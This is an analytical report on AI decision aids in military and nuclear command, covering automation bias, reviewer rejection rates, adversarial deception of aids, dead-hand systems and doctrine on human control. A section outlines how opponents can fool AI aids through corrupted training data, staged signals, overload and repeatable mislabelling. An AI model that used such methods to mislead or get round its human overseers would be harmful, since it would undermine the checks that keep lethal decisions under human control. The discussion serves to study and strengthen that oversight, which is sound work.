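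RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot settle the question without access to the military's systems. Knowing how often reviewers reject recommendations would help a great deal. If 10% of an aid's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they must reject at least 6% of all recommendations. A rejection rate near zero would suggest that reviewers were rubber-stamping the recommendations, however long each review took. Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic whom Elliott cites, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject the machine's recommendations, but Elliott gives no rate.

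Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats +972 Magazine's claim that officers approved targets in seconds. Ben Daniel also argues that reviewing strikes one at a time reveals very little about the total harm, which would hold even if the officers took longer. By November 10, 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Strategic command has a similar problem, because a staff could approve 400 individually reasonable strikes a day and widen a war without any leader having decided to widen it.

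### What happens to people who only monitor

If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases and an officer reviews 20 cases a day, an error will come up about once every 50 working days. To catch it, the officer has to review every case as carefully as the first, with no sign of which recommendation is wrong.

Analysts can also lose skill. An analyst who identifies launchers from photographs every day learns what a decoy looks like and finds out which guesses were wrong. After two years of approving a machine's labels, the same analyst may be slower to spot a decoy and less confident about objecting. A new analyst who has only approved labels may never have learned to spot one.

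In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that users gradually come to give a machine's reasoning at least as much weight as their own. They report no measurements, so it remains unclear how quickly this happens to military staff.

A command may judge the effect of a strike using the same data systems that recommended it. If the database wrongly lists a warehouse as a barracks, the software may record a destroyed barracks, and the reviewer who approved the strike will count the approval as a success. Years of experience would then make the reviewer more confident without improving their judgment.

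### Who gets the blame?

When an approved recommendation turns out to be wrong, the approval is usually the only clear human act on record. Annett and Giordano argue that responsibility is shared by the designers, the commanders who authorised the system and the people who operate it. The designers' choices may be years old and hard to trace, so investigators can easily blame only the person who approved the recommendation.

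Militaries have not worked out what they can fairly expect of the person with the final say. According to The Cove, an Australian Army forum, published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for judging a commander who had less than 90 seconds and an AI-written recommendation.

Blaming a reviewer is fair if the reviewer could have found the error with the time and information available, and could have refused without being punished. An officer who ignores a photograph showing a playground at the target is at fault. If the photograph was in a system the officer couldn't open, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the process. An officer who knows that no real check is possible and approves the target anyway shares responsibility for the result, even if the commanders who set the pace bear more of it.

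### When the human is the weaker part

People sometimes overrule machines and turn out to be right. Petrov dismissed a false missile warning, and Talbert's analyst found the man the software had missed. Neither could have intervened if the machine had acted alone, which is a good reason to keep a person involved.

People may also decide badly without an aid. In the Iran survey, more than 20% of participants preferred a nuclear strike on civilians even when continuing the ground war would have killed only 100 American soldiers. When expected American losses were low, support was about the same whether the strike would kill 100,000 people or 2 million. A leader with similar instincts might overrule an aid that correctly recommended restraint.

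Adding a human can reduce safety, as Kahn shows with the launch of F/A-18 fighters from aircraft carriers. During a catapult launch, the flight computer sets the correct angle, and a pilot who interferes makes a crash more likely. The Navy's manual therefore tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" while watching closely. Catapult launches are frequent and their results are easy to judge. Neither is true of advice on nuclear war, so the example is a poor argument for deferring to a machine there. But it does show that a command should test its reviewers as well as its software.

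### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to check a recommendation. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of proposals from a US advocacy group, recommends a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. Commanders could waive it, and it would not cover defences that must react immediately. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but nobody could look up a building's recent history in that time. A command should instead measure how long its staff take to open the evidence and compare it with another source, then limit the number of recommendations to what they can check.

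The reviewer also needs information that did not pass through the aid. Talbert suggests that the person who finds a target should not also authorise the strike, and that software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. He also wants doctrine to require systems to show competing explanations and other targets. At higher levels, Shanahan's proposal would help by requiring staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A president who knew that a model had written the summary could ask an adviser what was in the original reports.

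People must be able to refuse a recommendation in practice as well as on paper. Talbert points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will tend to approve. Pressure from above can have the same effect. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the Gaza war. The military chief said the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets." A junior analyst would need strong protection to keep rejecting recommendations in that atmosphere. Talbert also proposes that whoever authorises a strike should state in one sentence why the target qualifies, and pause if they cannot. Under pressure, though, people may start pasting in the same sentence every time.

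Finally, reviewers need practice at finding errors and at working without the aid. Planting errors in exercises can train reviewers and measure their skill. If staff catch 30 of 50 planted errors, a headquarters can estimate their detection rate at 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. Repeating the exercise at wartime speed would show how far that rate falls. Senior leaders need to take part too. Blair writes that in exercises and real events the president's advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency call in time, so a president should also rehearse questioning a recommendation without them.

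## What changes when the adversary can deceive the system or automate its own response?

Exercises can show how often a staff catches an aid's ordinary mistakes, but an enemy can choose which mistake to cause and when. The enemy may also have fast aids, so that each side's software responds to the other's. In the extreme case, automated retaliation, a machine performs a command role itself.

### How an opponent can exploit an aid

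An opponent who knows what a headquarters relies on can try to control what reaches it. The general methods work on people as well as machines:

- False data: the opponent changes the records that an aid learns from or consults. Example: Su and colleagues warn that a cyber operation could skew an aid's advice by corrupting its training data.
- Staged signals: the opponent does something real so that sensors will record it. Example: trucks drive towards a border that the army has no plan to cross.
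- Overload: the opponent creates more activity than the staff and software can sort. Example: dozens of decoys move on the same night as the real launchers.
- Lost data: the opponent jams or destroys sensors. Example: a radar goes silent, and the map still shows yesterday's positions.

Staffs can be overloaded even when nobody is trying to overload them. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) recounts that in 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not put the evidence together until January 1963, after the missile crisis. O'Brien uses the case to argue for software that sorts intelligence. The argument is good, but if staffs rely on a single filter, an opponent can mislead them by fooling that filter alone.

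Staged signals do the most harm when an aid's developers assumed that nobody would stage them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is preparing an attack, and that a pattern of truck movements appears in 90% of real preparations and 5% of quiet periods. By Bayes' rule, seeing the pattern raises the chance of an attack to 67%. If the rival starts staging the pattern to frighten a neighbour into concessions, so that it appears in half of quiet periods, seeing it should raise the chance only to 17%, but an aid trained on data from before the staging would still display 67%.

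A predictable aid is an especially good target for deception. Once an opponent finds an arrangement of vehicles that the software mislabels, the same arrangement will probably work again in every headquarters that uses the software.

Random checks help expose deception. If analysts compare a random 20% of the aid's labels with an independent source, and a check always exposes a fake, a deception that needs ten false labels has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of going undetected. Checks on a fixed schedule would be less effective because the opponent could learn the schedule.

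O'Brien doubts that software would handle deception better than people do. A program can beat the best human players at the board game Go, but in Go both players can see every stone. Chris McGuire, a former US arms control official, is less worried and points out in ChinaTalk that AI can also help identify fakes.

### Two fast systems facing each other

Suppose two nuclear-armed rivals, North and South, each have an aid that assesses the other's moves and recommends a response within a minute.

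1. North sends extra drones to the border as a precaution.
2. South's aid labels the flights as preparation for a strike and recommends moving missile launchers out of their bases. Officers approve quickly, because a delay could cost them the launchers.
3. North's aid detects the launchers moving, which matches its examples of attack preparations, and recommends putting bombers on alert. A duty officer agrees.
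4. South's leaders assume that North's leaders alerted the bombers as a deliberate threat.
5. Each side concludes that the other reacts faster than it had expected, and cuts its own time for approval.

Nobody in this example has broken a rule or wanted a war. Suppose that checking the label in step 2 against another source takes 20 minutes. South would find its mistake before North responded if the two sides made one move an hour. But if they make one every five minutes, four more moves have happened by then, and the launchers and bombers really are on alert, so correcting the label no longer removes the danger.

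Some rivals already have almost no time to assess an attack. In May 2025 Indian BrahMos cruise missiles struck an air base at Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to speed up its response with AI. A faster aid could report the missile's path sooner, but its assessment of the warhead would still be a guess, because radar can't show what is inside a missile.

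Automated systems have already caused damage at this speed in financial markets. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars in market value within minutes. The market recovered, but the damage from bombing a city would be permanent.

Leaders might respond to this danger by slowing down. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) points out that leaders usually want to keep control over escalation, and that militaries want systems that work. But it also warns that a government may loosen its control over nuclear weapons if it fears losing a fast conventional war before it has time to think.

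### The CSIS crisis games

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment on how people behave when they don't know how a rival uses AI. In early 2023, researchers ran two crisis games with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led Green, a nuclear power whose ally had a dispute at sea with nuclear-armed Purple. Researchers randomly divided them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group knew the extent of Purple's AI.

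Purple escalated over three rounds, from the dispute to limited strikes on Green's ally and then to conventional strikes on Green's satellites, warning radars and air bases.

| What the researchers compared | Effect of not knowing about Purple's AI |
|---|---|
| Mix of diplomatic, economic, military and information measures | No significant difference |
| Average strength of the first response | No significant difference |
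| Part of Purple's military network to attack | No significant difference |
| Estimated risk of nuclear escalation, in rounds two and three | No significant difference in either round |
| Military response in the last round | Significantly more aggressive, but not nuclear |

There were also hints of a difference in the first round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of measure ten times, compared with four times in the other group, because they expected Purple's systems to detect a weak signal. The other group used medium-strength measures more often to probe Purple (60% of choices, compared with 36%).

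In the discussions, some players who knew about Purple's AI wanted to slow the crisis by confusing the aids that advised its leaders. In the other group, some worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its models with outdated information and make their advice even worse. Fooling a rival's aid is therefore risky, because the aid might recommend something rash instead of something harmless.

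The null results are too weak to support CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. With about 15 players in each group, a gap on a yes-or-no choice would have to reach roughly 35 percentage points to be statistically significant. Players also discussed their choices together, so one persuasive player could have swayed everyone in the room. The one significant result could also be a false positive, because six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 26% chance of producing at least one.

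Purple's moves were fixed in advance, so the games did not test two fast systems reacting to each other. They also took place when ChatGPT was only a few months old, so the players may have imagined much weaker aids than those available now. Payne's 2026 tournament set models against each other, but without human staffs. A better game would put people on both sides and give each side a working aid.

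Other war games suggest that people would exploit a weakness in a rival's nuclear command if they found one. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes experiments by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which many players who had a cyber weapon for this purpose used it. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with the weapon launched a nuclear attack, but without the rate among groups that lacked it, we can't tell whether the weapon made an attack more likely.

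### What is known about Perimeter

The best-known system for retaliating after the leadership is dead is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. Russia's defence ministry says it entered service in 1986, and the commander of the missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty (Ryabikhin, 2019, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*). Few other details are official.

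The usual account runs as follows:

1. Someone in authority turns the system on, probably in a crisis.
2. Sensors look for radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure that would indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they find one, the system checks whether it can still reach the leadership.
4. If it can't, it passes the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker.
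5. Once someone gives the order, special rockets take off and transmit it to the surviving missiles.

Sources disagree mainly about step 4. The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports that the system would trigger missile launches automatically, with no officers involved. RAND describes it as allowing a launch without oversight from national leaders, which could be true whether or not officers are involved. Accounts also differ on whether and when the Soviet Union fully deployed it. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* cites a former Soviet colonel who said it came online in 1985. Ryabikhin mentions a claim that AI software now runs its central component, but calls it unconfirmed.

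If officers in a bunker make the launch decision, Perimeter automates the detection of an attack but delegates the launch to them. The system may even have made a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. The nuclear explosions it detects are also harder to fake than radar blips.

Perimeter still has dangers of its own. RAND treats a false indication of attack by the system as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war. An enemy that destroyed communications in a conventional war could also unintentionally meet one of the system's conditions, which is why CSIS warns against blinding a rival. Ukrainian drones have already damaged Russian early-warning radars.

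### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that the United States may need an automated system too. Their argument has five steps:

1. Deterrence works only if enemies believe that the United States will detect a nuclear attack and answer it.
2. The time to do so is shrinking. Soviet bombers needed hours to arrive, land-based missiles need about 30 minutes, and a hypersonic cruise missile may need only six. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect at all.
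3. These weapons could disable the command system before the president decides, so an enemy might come to think that a surprise attack would succeed.
4. The alternatives have serious drawbacks. Relying on forces that can survive a first strike means accepting many American deaths. Striking first on intelligence warnings goes against American values. Giving enemies equally short warning might push them into arms control, but it could also start a race.
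5. The president could therefore choose responses in advance and let an AI system detect an attack, select the matching response and order it.

This goes further than the usual account of Perimeter, because the machine would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons instead of waiting for explosions. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that AI fails often and no system can learn from repeated nuclear wars as a Go program learns from repeated games. They say their main concern is the shrinking time to respond, whichever remedy the country chooses.

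*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, their follow-up in War on the Rocks five years later, adds safeguards. A newly elected president would work through attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. During an attack, the system would remind the president of the closest choice if it was in manual mode, or carry that choice out if it was in automatic mode. The president could switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the enemy. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they did not.

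Manual mode has merit because presidents rarely rehearse these decisions, and a choice made calmly over several days is likely to be better than one made after a one-minute briefing. But this benefit doesn't require a dead hand. Agreement among several algorithms also offers limited protection, because all of them might classify data like NORAD's 1979 test attack as a real attack. An enemy who learned how the system sorted attacks could also design one to trigger the mildest response.

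O'Brien disputes the second and third steps. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider launched on a missile, is slower over long distances than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it would give the president more time. For decades, submarines off the American coast have been able to threaten Washington with cruise missiles.

### Do automated threats work?

Automation might also make an aggressive nuclear threat more believable. Adversaries often doubt such threats because carrying them out would invite retaliation. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does much the same thing.

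Three experiments in Britain tested this. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public saw one version, while members of Parliament (MPs) saw both.

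| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes: 20% strongly opposed defying Russia, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No: 39.1%, against 38.5% | Yes: support for defying Russia was about 9 points lower |

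The second experiment left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which may explain its weaker result. The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because automation made them readier to back down without making them think a launch more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates, or felt that an unprecedented machine threat would make retreat easier to justify to voters. The nine-point difference also represents only about ten MPs, and seeing both versions may have prompted them to answer differently.

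An explicit threat had some effect even without automation. In the first experiment, the share of people who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat, whether or not it was automated. But explicit threats also increased support for British military spending, which an aggressor would not want.

The experiments did not test the hardest part of making such a threat, which is getting an adversary to believe it. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove this because it would not want to show its enemies the code. It would also have a reason to bluff, since a fake system could bring the same advantage without the risk.

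### How much risk is the gain worth?

Suppose a government that makes a threat believes automation would make its opponent 9 percentage points more likely to back down, and considers a mistaken launch 1,000 times as harmful as a failed threat. Automation is then worthwhile to that government only if the chance of a mistaken launch during the crisis is below 0.09 ÷ 1,000, or about 1 in 11,000. By the testing formula used earlier, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 33,000 crises without a mistaken launch. Even that record would not show that the system could withstand deliberate deception, such as a third country hacking it to start a war between its enemies.

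Letting people stop the launch would reduce the risk, but it would also bring back the doubt that automation was supposed to remove. The threat is more credible because nobody can take it back, so engineers can't remove the danger without losing some of that credibility.

Governments may well recognize the risk of letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate that decision, and that arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines are greater concerns.

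### Would submarines do the same job?

To deter a nuclear attack, a country needs enough weapons that would survive the attack and someone able to order their use. The United States always has missile submarines at sea, as O'Brien points out, and a surprise attack on Washington would not destroy them. They could retaliate hours later, so the speed of an automatic launch would hardly be needed for deterrence. An automatic launch also would not prevent the American deaths that Lowther and McGiffin cite as a reason not to rely on survivable forces, because firing back does not stop warheads already in flight.

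That leaves the problem of who gives the order if the president is dead or out of contact. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, or letters of last resort, a leader's sealed instructions to submarine captains. All of these keep the decision with people. McGuire also thinks automation offers the United States little, because the country trusts its officers to carry out a launch order. He says Russia's leaders built their system because they trusted their officers less.

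Russia already has second-strike forces, meaning nuclear forces that could retaliate after a nuclear attack, yet a threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia is still hard to believe. Such forces therefore do not supply the kind of credibility that the British experiments measured, and automation offers more to a government that wants to coerce its neighbours than to one that wants to deter an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces as the surest protection against automated threats. But Britain has nuclear-armed submarines, and some of its MPs were more willing to back down anyway.

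The argument for relying on submarines also assumes that they stay hidden. McGuire doubts that the United States can count on them staying hidden even for the next five to ten years, because AI is good at finding faint signals in noisy data. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House official, doesn't think such detection is close. If McGuire is right, countries that depend on submarines will feel more pressure to launch quickly or automate. A 2024 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report cited by Su and colleagues proposes missiles on road vehicles as a backup. People would remain in charge of the launch, but drones and AI may make these vehicles easier to find as well.

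## What do current doctrine, law and international agreements require?

Governments have made firmer commitments to having a person order a nuclear strike than to having a person check the advice behind that order. Most of these commitments are policy statements that a government can withdraw, and no treaty deals specifically with AI in nuclear command.

It is easier to compare the texts by following one decision through five stages:

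- Warning. Example: a satellite reports a missile launch.
- Assessment. Example: analysts judge whether the launch is an attack.
- Options. Example: staff draft three possible responses.
- Choice. Example: the president picks one.
- Execution. Example: crews check that the order is genuine and carry it out.

### American nuclear policy

The broadest American commitment is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, summarises it as a commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the stages before a decision, but only to actions that someone considers critical. A program that filters news reports may be treated as routine office software, even though it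 could remove a report that is important to the decision.

The Review guides the executive branch only while an administration keeps it. General Cotton repeated the promise to the Senate in March 2025, after the change of president. A year later, his successor wrote that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" of interpreting vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Strategic Command also does much ordinary intelligence and office work, so the remark does not establish that AI now helps assess nuclear warnings.

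The nearest thing to a statute is U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act. In the "sense of Congress", which is an opinion, legislators welcomed AI as a way to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. In the "statement of policy", they said AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards and named three concerns: how the weapons function, how crews validate orders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The section contains no penalty or reporting requirement.

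All three concerns belong to the last stage. If a language model misreads a rival's exercise as an attack and the president orders a strike because of it, nobody has violated the policy as written if the crews check the order and turn their keys by hand. Summaries of the section tend to describe it more broadly. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, describes it as keeping human judgment over critical decisions such as the use of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers describes it as a call for a human in the loop. Congress may well have intended that, but the wording presupposes a decision by the president and protects the steps that follow it.

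### Rules for weapons and rules for staff software

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main order on autonomy, applies to the whole department. Its 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". SIPRI notes that the United States promises human control in nuclear decisions but only human judgment over conventional force. The difference matters because an officer can exercise judgment in advance, by setting the area and time in which a weapon may pick its own targets.

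The directive concerns weapon systems, so it largely does not cover headquarters software such as Maven, which recommends targets for other units' aircraft. American planning doctrine calls for several courses of action, but a staff could comply by using one language model to generate three options.

Current US policy encourages greater use of AI. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aimed to make the Pentagon "AI-first" and to have its AI contracts permit any lawful use. That leaves the law as the main limit, but it barely covers advice from AI.

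### Britain, France and NATO

Britain and France have pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions on nuclear use. They and the United States jointly submitted this principle to a treaty conference in 2022, as Su and colleagues note. Britain's defence AI policy of the same year adds that its nuclear weapons will remain under human political control regardless of any AI in its strategic systems. However, a prime minister with that control could still act on a faulty summary.

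NATO's 2021 AI strategy comes closer to addressing the use of AI for the wrong tasks. The allies agreed that each AI application should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested for them. A headquarters that followed this principle could not use a model tested only for summarising reports to forecast a rival's intentions. But the strategy is a political commitment that sets no minimum test score and has no outside body to enforce it.

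### Russia, China and the other nuclear powers

Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea have not. The wording varies by state, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. One condition that permits their use is reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia. The doctrine does not define "reliable", so the warning system's software and operators largely determine whether the condition is met.

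China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. AI Frontiers says that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, currently Xi Jinping, may order their use. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. That is mildly reassuring, though a secret project would not appear among published requests.

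North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may mean only that officers have standing orders to fire, but the law does not rule out letting a machine decide.

Even identical promises could cover different things. Su and colleagues report that Chinese usage of "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software for technical systems, whereas the American term includes situational awareness and planning. Countries may also disagree about what control involves, and some may accept a human "on the loop", meaning that the machine acts unless someone stops it.

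### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that China's separate official summary made the same point. The pledge is not legally binding, and it covers only one stage, the decision itself.

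In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to work on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That November, after the two met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement on military AI in general. He referred to AI as "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for the technology.

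The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes an interview in which Bessent described the agreement in several ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would include routine ones. He also said that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved, a much narrower commitment that today's armed forces already meet. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, so there is no official text to check these descriptions against. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

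### A clause on automation bias

More than 50 states, including the United States, Britain and France, have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which Washington launched in 2023. China and Russia have not. The declaration is unusual because it deals directly with how people use advice. The endorsing states say they should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". They also say that military AI should have well-defined uses and be rigorously tested for those uses.

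The clause applies as much to a warning officer as to a pilot. But its remedy is training, which does little for an officer who has no means of checking the machine's output. An early version also contained the pledge on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which the United States removed before other states signed up.

The text agreed at a September 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI included a similar nuclear pledge. About 60 countries endorsed the text, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), including the United States, Britain and France. Su and colleagues also list Pakistan among them. China and India did not endorse it.

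### The General Assembly's vote

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's resolution of December 1, 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, whether or not they contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and that rule out systems which "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Such resolutions are not binding, even when they use the word "demands".

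The Assembly also expressed concern about automation bias, but it oddly listed the bias among flaws that affect training data and the design of algorithms. The passage does not mention the people who read the machine's output, in whom the bias arises.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and not one nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, set out how they voted and why:

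| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-armed states' reasons |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in national practice |
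| India | Abstained | No reason reported |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | No reason reported |

*Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, an opinion article in South Asia Monitor, suggests that India wanted consensus-based rules that would not burden some states more than others.

Britain and France therefore voted against a text that quotes their own pledge with approval. Russia's objection would be stronger if the five recognised nuclear powers had used their existing forum to discuss AI. Since 2009 they have sponsored a joint dialogue on nuclear risk among experts and young scholars, but the Future of Life Institute found in early 2025 that it left AI out. Experts from the five countries did hold a separate online meeting on AI in 2024.

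The Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI the same day. The United Nations recorded 167 votes for it and 5 against, including Russia and the United States. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024. This time its delegation objected to "a global governance regime" for a critical technology, according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia put forward its own AI resolution in November 2026, and an Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. The text expressly excludes military uses, according to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) from the Russian news site CNews.

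### Two treaty conferences in 2026

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries renounce nuclear weapons and five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Member states review the treaty every few years. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes the failure mainly to a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme, so AI was not the main cause.

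Negotiators had already removed the draft's language on AI in nuclear command. According to InDepthNews, only Russia had opposed that language. Even if negotiators had agreed on a document, it would not have covered the issue.

The 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons did reach agreement on December 4, 2026. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and specifically warned about AI in early-warning systems, as Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, so the governments that agreed to this warning have no nuclear forces of their own.

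### The texts compared by stage

In the table, "general" means that the wording plausibly covers a stage without setting a specific rule for it.

| Text | Force | Warning | Assessment | Options | Choice | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French "informing and executing" pledges | National policy | General | General | General | Yes | Yes |
| Section 1638 | US law, no penalty | Welcomes AI in network security | No | Welcomes AI in planning | Assumed | Yes |
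| Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Pentagon | No | No | Mostly no | Yes, for weapons | Yes, for weapons |
| Russian nuclear doctrine | National policy | Information must be "reliable" | No | No | Yes | No |
| US–China pledge, 2024 | Political | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| US–China agreement, 2026, as Bessent described it | Political, unwritten | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | Political | Training and testing | Training and testing | Training and testing | Training and testing | Training and testing |
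| UN resolution | Recommendation | General | General | General | Yes | Yes |

Specific protections apply mainly to the last two stages. No text in the table contains a rule written for assessment or for drafting options, where an aid can do most to shape a decision without anyone noticing. Half of the texts cover these earlier stages in general terms, but the wording does not specify what a human must see, check or be able to refuse.

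The main exception is in the ordinary law of war. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a binding treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. This duty to assess the target applies whether a person or a program proposed it. At Minab, it would have meant checking what the building was. The United States never ratified the protocol, though the Pentagon accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

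The article helps only a little in strategic command. It concerns the choice of targets, so it does not govern judgments about whether a radar signal is an attack or what a rival intends. Less is also "feasible" as time runs out. When Britain and France joined the protocol, they declared that its new rules cover only conventional weapons.

### Was vagueness the price of agreement?

Narrower commitments seem to attract more support from nuclear-armed states. The United States and China both accepted a single sentence about the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The wider formula, which also covers informing and executing that decision, has the support of the three Western nuclear powers, and of Pakistan through the Seoul text. None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the General Assembly's demand for oversight of whole systems. Mennesson and Harjani defend modest aims, arguing that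 direct constraints on those states would have been unrealistic and that the resolution instead creates a place where rules can develop.

The resolution's breadth only partly explains the Western powers' objections. They already accept a formula that also covers the earlier stages of warning and assessment, and their stated complaint was that the resolution ignored AI's benefits. Vague wording does not guarantee agreement either. According to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, the five recognised nuclear powers forced the removal of firm disarmament commitments at the 2026 review conference, leaving a mild call for dialogue. The conference still failed.

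According to AI Frontiers, Biden and Xi found it easy to agree to the 2024 pledge because neither would ever have considered letting a machine decide. If so, the two leaders gave up nothing, and the pledge is poor evidence that they would accept limits on the decision aids their staffs do want.

### Can anyone check?

A pledge that nobody can verify does little to reassure a rival. Under New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in 2026, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. But an inspector visiting a command post would learn almost nothing about whether the officer or the software was making the assessment. Technicians could also change the software the day after the inspectors left.

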